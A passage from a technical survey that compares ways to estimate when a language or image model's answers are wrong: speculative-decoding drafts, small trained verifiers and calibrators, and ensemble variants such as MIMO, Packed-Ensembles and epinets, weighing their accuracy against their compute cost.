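More seriously, scores from the base model's own single pass may work better than any of these methods. Zhang and colleagues tested several such scores with the same 8B model on GSM8K. TokUR's epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.783, almost exactly what Park and colleagues found. DeepConf, which uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step, had 0.833, and summing the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens gave 0.800. The two studies sampled answers differently, so the comparison is indirect, but Park and colleagues did not show that six drafts improve on scores that need no extra pass. On MATH500, where Park and colleagues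 did not test drafts, TokUR did better, with 0.829 against 0.814 for summed log-probabilities and 0.719 for DeepConf.

### The compute for six drafts

Park and colleagues describe the extra compute as negligible, but this depends on the baseline. The 1B version uses 42% less compute than three noisy passes of the base model and 75% more than one ordinary pass.

One table puts the compute of the version with 3B drafts at 0.75 times TokUR's, and another puts it at 1.08 times. The lower figure counts only the six drafts (18 billion parameters, compared with 24 billion for TokUR). The higher figure also counts the 8B pass that the distance term needs, so it is the right one for the whole method. The method therefore uses slightly more compute than TokUR, which it aims to replace.

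The count for TokUR is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues use two noisy passes by default instead of three, but they also need an ordinary pass to write the answer, so the total is still 24 billion parameters per token. The count for the drafts may be too low because it assumes that a single 8B pass both writes the answer and provides $p_T$. If an operator wants the original model's answers but uses the separately trained model for $p_T$, the 1B version needs 22 billion parameters per token, nearly as many as TokUR.

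Most operators would have to add the six drafts specifically to estimate uncertainty, which weakens the strongest argument for drafts, that they are already running. Ordinary speculative decoding uses only one draft. Leviathan and colleagues found that drafts about a hundredth of the base model's size usually worked best, while the drafts here are about an eighth or three-eighths of its size. Many leading drafts are now small added layers that use the base model's internal features, as Liu and colleagues describe, rather than separate language models. A single 1B draft would add only about 13%, but Park and colleagues do not report how well one draft detects wrong answers.

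### Acceptance as a signal

A system that already uses speculative decoding could track how often the base model accepts the draft model's tokens. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this with counters, which need no extra model passes, although its purpose is to detect tampering with models.

A high acceptance rate shows that the draft and base models agree, but both may still be uncertain. The base model accepts a drafted token with probability $\sum_y \min(p(y), q(y))$, the overlap between the two models' predictions. If both models give the same two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the base model always accepts the drafted token, even though both models are maximally uncertain about which of the two is right.

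Measurements also suggest that acceptance is a poor measure of uncertainty. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) tested a 1.1-billion-parameter draft model with Llama-2-7B on 200 prompts. The correlation between entropy and acceptance was −0.15 to −0.20, and chat had the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate of the task types. *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports that errors often arise when both models are uncertain but agree on a plausible token. Its method rejects such tokens and has the base model choose again, which often gives better answers than using the base model alone.

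Some newer draft models produce a confidence score, but this can also be misleading. In *DSpark* (2026), the score estimates the probability that the base model will accept a token. It could be perfectly calibrated for predicting acceptance and still be high for every mistake the two models share.

Measuring the disagreement between two models directly is more promising. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) averages it over the 100 tokens where it is greatest. On MATH500, this average predicted failures better than the first model's own entropy (scores of 0.773 and 0.718). But the study uses the second model to correct the first model's reasoning, so the second model is probably not the weaker one.

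### One draft that reads a coding agent's work

The best evidence for using a single small draft model comes from *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026). In this paper, Qwen3-Coder-480B fixes software by writing and running commands. The draft model, Qwen3-4B, reads the larger model's output to predict whether the next command will run without an error. The method builds on the same idea as cross-model perplexity.

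Grotov and Malykh summarise the draft's predictions separately for the agent's reasoning and its commands, because failures look different in each. When a command fails, the draft's entropy tends to be higher than usual on the reasoning before it but lower on the command itself. A logistic regression combines 50 such measurements into one score.

| Method | AUROC on SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|
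| Agent states its confidence | 0.57 |
| Untrained draft | 0.61 |
| Trained draft, reasoning and commands combined | 0.71 |
| Trained draft, reasoning and commands separate | 0.77 |
| Method using the agent's own probabilities | 0.82 |

Training the draft on 10,000 of the agent's past sessions made a large difference, unlike in Park and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Llama-3.2-3B could already handle school mathematics written by a model from its own family, while a general 4B model is less suited to long coding sessions. The benefit was partly specific to the agent whose sessions were used for training. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sessions, an untrained draft had an AUROC of 0.60, a draft trained on Qwen's sessions had 0.69, and one trained on Claude's sessions had 0.76.

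The large model uses about 35 billion of its parameters for each token, so a 4-billion-parameter draft that reads each token once adds about 11% to the compute. The draft takes about a tenth of a second per step on an A100 GPU, and training took about 50 GPU-hours. An operator who can see the agent's own probabilities would do better to use those, but many commercial models don't provide them.

Grotov and Malykh also used the score to block commands that seemed likely to fail and have the agent plan again. On SWE-Bench Verified, the command failure rate fell from 21% to 15%, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens. But it solved 44% of the tasks, down from 49%. These figures come from single runs, so the drop could be partly chance. It could also be a real loss, because the system blocked 14% of the commands that would have worked, and the agent did not always solve the task after planning again.

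## Small trained verifiers that score a larger model's answers

A companion can also learn from examples which of the base model's answers are wrong. The operator collects the base model's answers to questions with known solutions, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the companion to predict the mark from the question and the answer. The companion then serves as a verifier and reads each new answer once, which takes little compute if the verifier is small. The verifiers in the section on free-form answers had no such training and did poorly when researchers asked them directly whether an answer was correct.

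### Two uses for a verifier's score

The verifier's score can serve as an uncertainty estimate by giving the probability that a single answer is right. The system can also have the base model write many answers to the same question, say 100, and return the one with the highest score. This often raises accuracy, but higher accuracy isn't by itself evidence of better uncertainty estimates.

Suppose a verifier scores two answers to each of two questions. On the first question, it gives the right answer 0.4 and the wrong one 0.2. On the second, both answers are wrong, and it gives them 0.9 and 0.8. Choosing the higher-scoring answer to each question gives the best possible result, but the right answer chosen has a score of 0.4 and the wrong one has 0.9. A system that withheld answers scoring below 0.5 would therefore withhold the right answer and show the wrong one.

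A model that sees only the question can estimate how likely the base model is to get it right. This helps rank answers to different questions, but it can't help choose among answers to the same question because they all get the same score.

Choosing the answer with the highest score also makes that score less trustworthy. If a verifier gives 1% of wrong answers a score above 0.9 and its mistakes are independent, then on a question where all 100 answers are wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one scores above 0.9. A verifier that is well calibrated on single answers can therefore be overconfident about the answers it selects.

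### Training an auxiliary calibrator

Early work on using one model's confidence for another involved no training. Shrivastava and colleagues used Llama 2's confidence scores for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The scores helped GPT-3.5 much more, raising its average accuracy over all coverage levels from 59.0% with its own stated confidence to 72.1% with Llama 2's.

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, trained a separate model, called an auxiliary calibrator, to score a larger model's answers. It is a version of DeBERTaV3, a family of language models with fewer than half a billion parameters. Its only inputs are the question and the larger model's text, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. The researchers used about 12,000 questions for training and 1,500 for testing.

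They tried two training targets. The simpler one is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other is the base model's accuracy within a group of questions that a program has judged similar in meaning. If the base model answers four of five similar questions correctly, all five answers get a target of 0.8, including the wrong one. Training minimises the squared difference between the calibrator's output and the target.

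The table shows results with the group targets for two base models, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. CoQA contains questions about a given passage.

| Base model and questions | AUROC, probability of the answer's words | AUROC, stated percentage | AUROC, calibrator | ECE, probability of the answer's words | ECE, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 5% | 9% |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 8% | 4% |
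| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 11% | 2% |

The calibrator had the highest AUROC in all four settings. Its advantage over the probability of the answer's words was large on CoQA but small on TriviaQA, where its ECE was worse. For an operator who can see the base model's probabilities, whether a calibrator is worth using therefore depends on the task.

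A few of the rival methods had an even lower ECE, but some of those figures are doubtful. Vicuna's verbal confidence estimates on CoQA, for example, had an ECE of 0.00 but a Brier score of 0.45. A calibrated forecaster's Brier score can't be much above 0.25 on this scale, so the ECE is probably an artefact of the calculation. Vicuna also produced a usable estimate for only two-thirds of the questions.

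The group targets gave a much lower ECE than the right-or-wrong targets, for example 4% against 16% for Vicuna on CoQA. But the training with the right-or-wrong targets also weighted the examples so that right and wrong answers counted equally, which distorts the probabilities when most answers are right. This could explain part of the difference for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where 85% of its answers were right. It can't explain the difference on CoQA, where each model got about half right.

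The calibrator did reasonably well even when given only the question, so it partly learns which kinds of question the base model tends to get wrong. Adding the answer to its input helped, and adding the base model's reasoning helped further. Including the base model's stated confidence sometimes lowered the ECE.

### Learning from several models' mistakes

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained one verifier, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, on the answers of eight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The verifier reads the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it. Its score is the probability it gives to the word "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The main experiments use MMLU, with about 10,000 training answers from each model. The answers averaged about 200 tokens because the models wrote out their reasoning.

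Training made a large difference. An untrained yes-or-no judgment of Gemma3-27B's answers had an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.811 for a verifier trained on Gemma's answers and 0.865 for one trained on answers from all eight models. The eight-model verifier's advantage may come partly from having eight times as many answers to train on. On Spider, a set of database-query writing tasks, the eight-model verifier also ranked answers better than verifiers trained on a single model's answers.

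The table compares this verifier with base models that judged their own answers without special training. The last column assumes two FLOPs per parameter per token.

| Base model | In the training data | AUROC, base model's own judgment | AUROC, verifier | ECE, base model's own judgment | ECE, verifier | Increase in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Yes | 0.584 | 0.849 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 11% |
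| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.861 | 0.877 | 7.4% | 2.9% | 25% |
| Phi-3-mini | No | 0.643 | 0.876 | 4.2% | 1.7% | About 210% |

The Llama3-70B result is some of the best evidence that a small verifier can help a larger model. The verifier has about a ninth of Llama3-70B's parameters and takes about an eighth of a second per answer. At a 5% error rate, the system answered 30.0% more questions with this verifier than with Llama3-70B's own judgment, and 10.8% more than with a verifier trained on a single model's answers.

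Llama3-70B's own judgment is a weak baseline, but training the model to judge its own answers didn't close the gap. After training on those answers, Llama3-70B had an AUROC of 0.788, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B had 0.875. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a model has little privileged knowledge of whether it is right, and that a verifier's general knowledge matters more. Qwen3-8B is newer than Llama3-70B, so the two are probably closer in knowledge than in size.

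The verifier helped Qwen3-32B much less, raising its AUROC by only 0.016, and a temperature fitted to the base model's own judgment might have removed much of the difference in ECE. Asking the base model to judge its own answer also takes very little compute if the system saves the intermediate results it computed while writing that answer, because the model then processes only the extra question. An operator with a strong base model should try this before adding an 8-billion-parameter verifier.

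Xiao and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma 3 to judge whether Gemma3-27B's answers were right, and the smaller verifiers were less accurate. The 27-billion-parameter version judged 82.5% of answers correctly, the 12-billion version 81.2% and the 4-billion version 79.4%. Gemma3-27B answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been almost as accurate as using the smallest verifier. Accuracy here depends only on whether each score is above or below one half, so the 4-billion version could still rank answers usefully.

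### Choosing the best of many answers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) made the second use of verifiers well known. It introduced GSM8K and tested models from the GPT-3 family on it. A 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by its final number. A second 6-billion-parameter model learned to predict the marks. For each new problem, the second model chose one of 100 solutions written by the first.

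This system did slightly better than a single solution from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as roughly equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in model size. But the system used about seven times as much compute as the larger model needs for one solution, because it wrote and checked 100 solutions using 12 billion parameters per token for each. With equal compute, it could have written and checked only about 15.

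Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large model with a small verifier did significantly better than a small model with a large verifier, and that verification remained effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the model it checked. They suggest that the verifier often relies on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. This would also explain why accuracy fell when the 6-billion-parameter system chose from more than 400 solutions, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution with the right cues.

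Later work combined verifiers with better generators. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 68.2% of the GSM8K problems on its own and 81.5% with a separately trained verifier.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 existing verifiers into a system called Weaver, then trained one small model to imitate it. Weaver needs very few labelled answers because it estimates each verifier's reliability from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each of two verifiers accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Each then accepts 60% of all answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept the same answer 36% of the time, but they do so 40% of the time because both accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Comparing this extra agreement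 across many pairs shows which verifiers are the most reliable. The calculation assumes that verifiers make independent mistakes, so verifiers that share a bias would look more reliable than they are.

The small model is a 396-million-parameter version of ModernBERT. It learns to predict Weaver's combined score for each answer and then replaces all 33 verifiers. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Compute is relative to one answer from the 70-billion-parameter base model, assuming answers of equal length.

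| System | Compute | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, 100 answers, majority vote | 11 | 57.2% |
| 8B model, 100 answers, Weaver with small verifiers | 11 plus the verifiers | 70.0% |
| 70B model, one answer | 1 | 68.4% |
| 70B model, 11 answers, majority vote | 11 | About 71% |
| 70B model, 100 answers, majority vote | 100 | 72.2% |
| 70B model, 100 answers, 396M verifier | 100.6 | 86.0% |
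| 70B model, 100 answers, full Weaver | About 3,500 | 87.7% |

The figure for 11 answers comes from curves that Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted to their results, and it allows a comparison at nearly equal compute. With a budget of 11, the larger model with a simple majority vote did about as well as the smaller model with Weaver. Weaver's verifiers would take the smaller model's total above 11.

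Using the small verifier to score 100 answers from the 70-billion-parameter model gave a far larger gain for the added compute. It raised accuracy by almost 14 percentage points over a majority vote and added only 0.6% to the compute. But an operator who currently generates one answer would need about 100 times as much compute, nearly all of it for the base model.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that the small verifier saves 99.97% of Weaver's compute, a figure that seems to cover verification alone. Their totals fall from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations) per question, a saving of about 97%. These totals look too high, because a 70-billion-parameter model would have to write about 70,000 tokens per answer to use 1 exaFLOP on 100 answers. The ratios are probably more reliable than the totals.

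The small verifier also needs many training questions from the same source as the test questions. The 86.0% comes from training on 80% of each question set and testing on the rest. With 20% for training, average accuracy was 75.3%. With 10% it was 71.3%, slightly worse than a majority vote, and with 5% it was 68.4%, the same as taking the first answer. Training also requires a one-time step of generating 100 answers to each training question and running all 33 verifiers.

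These accuracy figures don't measure how well the verifier's score estimates the chance that the selected answer is right. Testing this would require the AUROC and ECE of the selected answers' scores.

### Better base models make errors that are harder to catch

Verifiers catch a smaller share of errors as the base model improves. *Variation in Verification* tested 15 models with 2 billion parameters or more, each of which checked solutions from all 15. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

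GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier shrank as the model being checked became stronger. For strong models, filtering answers with either verifier raised the share that were correct by at most about 10 percentage points. On the hardest problems, a more capable verifier was barely more accurate than a less capable one.

These verifiers were general-purpose models that wrote out their reasoning and gave a yes-or-no verdict, so the results may not apply fully to small trained verifiers. Leniency could also explain part of the decline, since the verifiers accepted more of the stronger models' right solutions too. A verifier that gives a numerical score could offset that leniency with a higher threshold. The verifier that Xiao and colleagues trained ranked Qwen3-32B's answers to MMLU questions as well as it ranked those of the much weaker Phi-3-mini. But it added little for Qwen3-32B,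 whose own judgment was already good.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a study of reviewers for longer documents and code, also suggests that a weak second model may not be enough. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 and had several models look for them. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain could come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest of the outside reviewers, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session.

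The reviewers had no special training for the task, and the errors were planted. A model may notice an error inserted into its work more easily than one it made itself, so the experiment could understate the value of using a different model as the reviewer.

### When the base model is replaced

Operators often replace their base models, so a verifier is more useful if it doesn't need retraining each time. The results for Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B are encouraging, because the verifier wasn't trained on either model's answers. For Phi-3-mini, it had a higher AUROC than a verifier trained specifically on that model's answers (0.876 against 0.853). For Qwen3-32B, the two were practically equal. When Xiao and colleagues removed the base models' names from the training data, AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the verifier learns therefore seems to apply to any model.

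A verifier trained on only one model's answers may transfer less well. Grotov and Malykh's draft model lost part of its benefit when they moved it from Qwen's coding sessions to Claude's. Coding differs too much from MMLU for a direct comparison, but collecting answers from several base models seems a sensible precaution for an operator who expects to switch models.

Changing the type of question hurt calibration more than changing the model. When Xiao and colleagues used the verifier trained on MMLU to score answers to TriviaQA questions, its AUROC matched that of a verifier trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 10.5% instead of 2.3%. Recalibrating its scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data, or about 700 labelled answers, lowered the ECE to 3.1%.

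A new base model can cause a similar error just by being more accurate. Suppose the old model was right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer was right started at 4 to 1. If the verifier scores an answer at 0.5, or even odds, the answer's text has lowered the odds by a factor of four. If the new model is right 95% of the time, the odds start at 19 to 1 and the same evidence lowers them to 4.75 to 1. That is a probability of 0.83, so the old score of 0.5 would be far too low.

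This correction assumes that the verifier scores the new model's wrong answers as low as it scored the old model's. If the new model's wrong answers are more convincing, the verifier will also be worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, which recalibration can't fix. The operator can check for this by labelling a few hundred of the new model's answers and comparing the verifier's AUROC with that of the new model's own confidence.

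## The same compute spent on a larger model or on another kind of ensemble

A companion is worth adding only if the same FLOPs would help less elsewhere. An operator who can use 10–20% more compute could instead choose a slightly larger base model, an ensemble whose members share one network, or a cascade, in which a small model handles the easy inputs. Most studies of these alternatives date from 2020 to 2022 and concern image classifiers trained from scratch. None includes a companion, but they give some idea of the results one would have to exceed.

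### One larger model

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found little support for the idea that disagreement between an ensemble's members carries information that no single model has. Belief in this idea was part of the reason deep ensembles became the standard remedy. Geoff Pleiss, a co-author of the paper, is also one of the three researchers behind the image-classifier Duos.

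One comparison tested an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks against a single WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of the same depth. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and about 0.210 on a later reproduction of its test set. They also tended to help on the same images. Their per-image improvements over one ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the reproduction. The correlation between two ensembles with equal scores would have been about as high.

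Abe and colleagues also examined disagreement directly, measuring a prediction's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. An ensemble's uncertainty then equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between their predictions, which is their disagreement. For example, if two members give one of two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble's probability is 0.7 and its uncertainty is 0.42, so disagreement contributes 0.08.

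Ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. But when the two kinds of images were matched on the members' average uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for both. The extra disagreement therefore came with extra uncertainty that the members already showed individually.

Ensembles had no special advantage when the images changed, either. A single model's error rate on the original test set largely predicts its error rate on a shifted one, and ensembles followed the same trend. Ensembles also followed the single-model trend for NLL and the Brier score, as did ensembles that mixed different architectures of similar accuracy. A single model that improved as much as the Duos on the original images might therefore have matched their gains on ImageNet V2 and iWildCam-OOD.

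*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation based on random-feature models, which apply many fixed random transformations to the input and learn only how to weight the results. When each model has more features than there are training examples, averaging four models with 200 features each gives nearly the same predictions as one model with 800.

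This is because adding features doesn't change the average prediction of such models, only how far individual models scatter around it. A model with four times as many features has roughly a quarter of the variance, and so does an average of four independent models. Disagreement between an ensemble's members therefore estimates how much the prediction would change if the model were larger, which is not necessarily the same as uncertainty caused by a lack of data.

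The theorem assumes that all ensemble members are of one kind and trained on the same data. The predictions of a companion model with a different design and its own pre-training don't vary around the same average as the base model's, so the theorem neither rules out nor guarantees a gain that a larger base model couldn't match.

Neither paper shows which option is better for the same compute. Abe and colleagues matched models by performance, not FLOPs. Dern and colleagues say the wide network in that comparison is four times as wide as the ensemble's members. If so, it would need up to 16 times the FLOPs of one ResNet-18, compared with four times for the ensemble, because the work in most layers grows with the square of the width.

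### Several smaller models with the same FLOPs

Two studies from Google found that an ensemble is often more accurate than a single larger model for the same compute. Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, trained image classifiers of several sizes and plotted accuracy against total FLOPs. Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, extended the comparison to larger models. EfficientNet is a family of classifiers ranging in size from B0, the smallest here, to B7.

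| Ensemble | FLOPs (billions) | Single model | FLOPs (billions) | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two EfficientNet-B0 | 0.8 | EfficientNet-B1 | 0.7 | Single model |
| Two EfficientNet-B3 | 3.6 | EfficientNet-B4 | 4.4 | Ensemble |
| One B3 and two B4 | 10.6 | EfficientNet-B6 | 19.1 | Almost equal |
| Two EfficientNet-B5 | 20.5 | EfficientNet-B7 | 37 | Equal |

The pair of B5 networks also took less time to train than one B7, at 96 against 160 days on a Google TPU chip.

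Wang and colleagues suggest that small models make mostly systematic errors, which averaging can't remove, while more of a large model's errors vary from one training run to the next. Accuracy gains from enlarging a model also shrink as the model grows. Going from B0 to B1 adds 77% to the FLOPs and 2.0 points to ImageNet accuracy, while going from B5 to B6 adds 85% and only 0.4 points. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of FLOPs between neighbouring sizes, 20% more compute adds about 0.6 points for B0 and 0.1 points for B5. Enlarging the base model is therefore a weaker alternative to adding a companion when the base model is already near the top of its family.

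These results are compatible with those of Abe and colleagues, who found that models with equal performance have similar uncertainty estimates, regardless of how they reached that performance. The Google studies found that, among large classifiers, an ensemble can match a single model's accuracy with fewer FLOPs. Together, these findings suggest that two B5 networks would match a B7 on uncertainty as well as accuracy, with 55% of the compute, but this is an inference because the Google studies measured only accuracy.

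Kondratyuk and colleagues also used an automated search to find ensembles of different architectures, expecting more varied mistakes, but ensembles that repeated the best single architecture worked better. This suggests that a different design may not be enough to make a companion useful. A separately pre-trained companion with a fitted weight has a better chance, because the networks in this study all learned from the same images and the ensembles gave every member equal weight.

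*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) reports the most relevant numbers on uncertainty. It compares three options on ImageNet: a single ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with twice as many filters per layer, and an ensemble of four standard ResNet-50s.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Time per image (single = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.943 | 3.9% | 1 |
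| One ResNet-50, double width | 77.9% | 0.938 | 7.2% | 2.6 |
| Four ResNet-50 | 77.5% | 0.877 | 3.1% | 4.1 |

The wider network was the most accurate but hardly improved the NLL, because it was badly calibrated. Here the larger model and the ensemble did differ in the quality of their confidence. However, the researchers didn't apply temperature scaling to either of them, and fitting that single number might have removed much of the wide network's disadvantage.

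For language models, the evidence favours a larger model over an ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with larger single models that had the same total number of parameters or took the same total compute to train. The gap generally narrowed, but most ensembles still had a higher loss than the larger model. Each ensemble's members were equal in size. The study measured how well the models predict text, so it doesn't show how well either option would identify wrong answers.

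### Ensembles that share one network

Several methods are designed to give the benefit of an ensemble with roughly one network. They differ in which parts of the network the ensemble members share, and some reduce memory use but not computation.

*BatchEnsemble*, from Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, stores one full weight matrix W per layer and two short vectors per member. Member i uses the matrix

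$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, each member adds 8,192 numbers to the 16.8 million that all members share. Four members of a small ResNet need only 10% more parameters than one network.

Wen and colleagues report that *BatchEnsemble* adds almost no computational overhead, but this holds only if the chip has idle capacity to process the members together. Every member still needs its own pass, so four members have a FLOPs balance of 3. Havasi and colleagues measured the same running time for *BatchEnsemble* as for four separate networks.

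Havasi and colleagues' MIMO (multi-input multi-output) method avoids the extra passes. During training, the network receives three different images at once and has three output layers, one for each image. Each output layer learns to ignore features of the other two images because they don't help it classify its own, so three nearly independent subnetworks form inside the network. To classify a new image, the system feeds in three copies and averages the three predictions. Only the first and last layers grow, which adds 0.01% to the FLOPs.

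The members of a multi-head ensemble share everything except the output layers. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) introduced TreeNets, which split into separate branches earlier in the network. Its best TreeNet was more accurate than an ordinary ensemble with 7% more parameters. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats the multi-head design as the extreme case of a TreeNet, and notes that branching later saves parameters but makes the members more alike.

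The table shows Havasi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet of 36 million parameters.

| Method | FLOPs (single = 1) | Time (single = 1) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 8.6% |
| Three heads | About 1 | 1.0 | 0.834 | 4.8% |
| MIMO, three subnetworks | 1.0001 | 1.0 | 0.690 | 2.2% |
| TreeNet, three branches | About 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.777 | 4.7% |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | About 4 | 4.0 | 0.740 | 5.6% |
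| Four half-width networks | About 1 | 1.3 | 0.694 | 1.7% |
| Four full networks | 4 | 4.0 | 0.666 | 2.1% |

MIMO and the half-width networks achieved almost 90% of the full ensemble's improvement in NLL with about as much compute as one network. Halving a network's width cuts its FLOPs to about a quarter, so four half-width networks use about as much compute as one full-width network. The 10–20% extra compute for a companion therefore looks high for a model that an operator trains from scratch.

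Better calibration explains only part of the gain from ensembling. In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 experiments, temperature scaling improved a single network's NLL by only about a quarter as much as an ensemble did. The ECE column is weaker evidence for ensembling because temperature scaling alone often lowers ECE as much as an ensemble does.

The advantage shrinks when the network has no spare capacity. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 didn't have room for two independent subnetworks, so Havasi and colleagues fed the same image to both inputs 60% of the time and let the subnetworks share features. MIMO then lowered NLL from 0.943 to 0.887 and ECE only from 3.9% to 3.7%.

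Packed-Ensembles make the separation explicit. Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, place M narrow subnetworks side by side in one network and share no weights between them. Each has α/M of the original width, so the total number of operations is roughly

$$M \times \left(\frac{\alpha}{M}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha^2}{M}$$

times that of the original. With four subnetworks and α = 2, this is the same as one network, and splitting the layers further can bring it lower.

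On CIFAR-100, a packed ResNet-50 used 23% fewer operations than a single ResNet-50 and had an ECE of 2.0%, compared with 8.9% for the single network and 2.6% for four full networks. On ImageNet, the packed version used α = 3, which by the formula more than doubles the operations, and its ECE was worse than the single network's (18.0% against 12.1%). Four full networks were worse still, at 23.3%. Averaging probably left these ImageNet ensembles underconfident, and the comparison again lacks a fitted temperature.

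### Sharing a pre-trained model

MIMO and Packed-Ensembles have to be built into a network's training from the start, so an operator can't add them to a downloaded model. The versions that work with pre-trained models give smaller gains or need more passes.

The simplest ensemble method is to retrain only the output layers. *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) freezes the pre-trained part of an image classifier and trains several output heads on top of it. This adds very little compute, but all the heads use the same features. Havasi and colleagues found that heads on a shared network gave nearly identical predictions on every test image.

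In *Multi-Head Multi-Loss Model Calibration*, Galdran, Verjans and colleagues (2023) make the heads differ by weighting the classes differently for each one during training. On two sets of medical images, the heads' averaged predictions were nearly as well calibrated as those of a deep ensemble.

Language models seem to have the same difficulty with shared features. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) tested ensembles on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one product in two shops. The members started from one pre-trained model and differed only in the starting weights of their output layer. ECE fell on two datasets and didn't change significantly on two others. The study suggests that the improvement was limited because the members' predictions were highly correlated.

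Changing weights throughout the model makes the ensemble members more varied. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) breaks each pre-trained weight matrix into directions, each with a strength, and gives every ensemble member its own strengths. On ARC-Easy science questions with LLaMA-2-7B, four members lowered ECE from 12.1% to 5.8% and NLL from 0.77 to 0.47. Two members lowered ECE to 8.5% but did not improve NLL, which was 0.78. Each member needs its own pass through the model, so four members have a FLOPs balance of 3, against 0.22 for the main language-model Duo. Temperature scaling would be the first thing to try on a model with an ECE of 12.1%.

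A pre-trained companion therefore has fewer alternatives than the CIFAR-100 table suggests, because the methods that add almost no compute either need training from scratch or reuse the features that produced the base model's mistakes.

### Epinets

An epinet is the closest relative of a companion. It is a small network whose output is added to a large model's logits, as in a Duo, but it reads the large model's internal features and has no pre-training of its own. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, define the combined logits for an input x as

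$$f(x, z) = \mu(x) + \sigma(\phi(x), z)$$

where μ is the base model, φ(x) is usually its last hidden layer, σ is the epinet and z is a list of random numbers. The system runs the base model once, draws many values of z, converts each set of combined logits into probabilities and averages them.

The epinet has a trainable part and a part with fixed random weights. The fixed part makes the output vary with z. The trainable part learns to give good predictions for every z, so it cancels that variation wherever the training examples determine the answer. Any remaining variation suggests that more data could change the prediction.

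Osband and colleagues illustrate the purpose with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A model gives each label a probability of 0.5, either because people disagree or because it has seen too few such drawings. Predicting two people's labels together separates these cases. The two labels match half the time if people disagree at random, but always match if the drawing has one right label that the model hasn't learned. An epinet can represent the difference because each value of z gives its own prediction for both labels.

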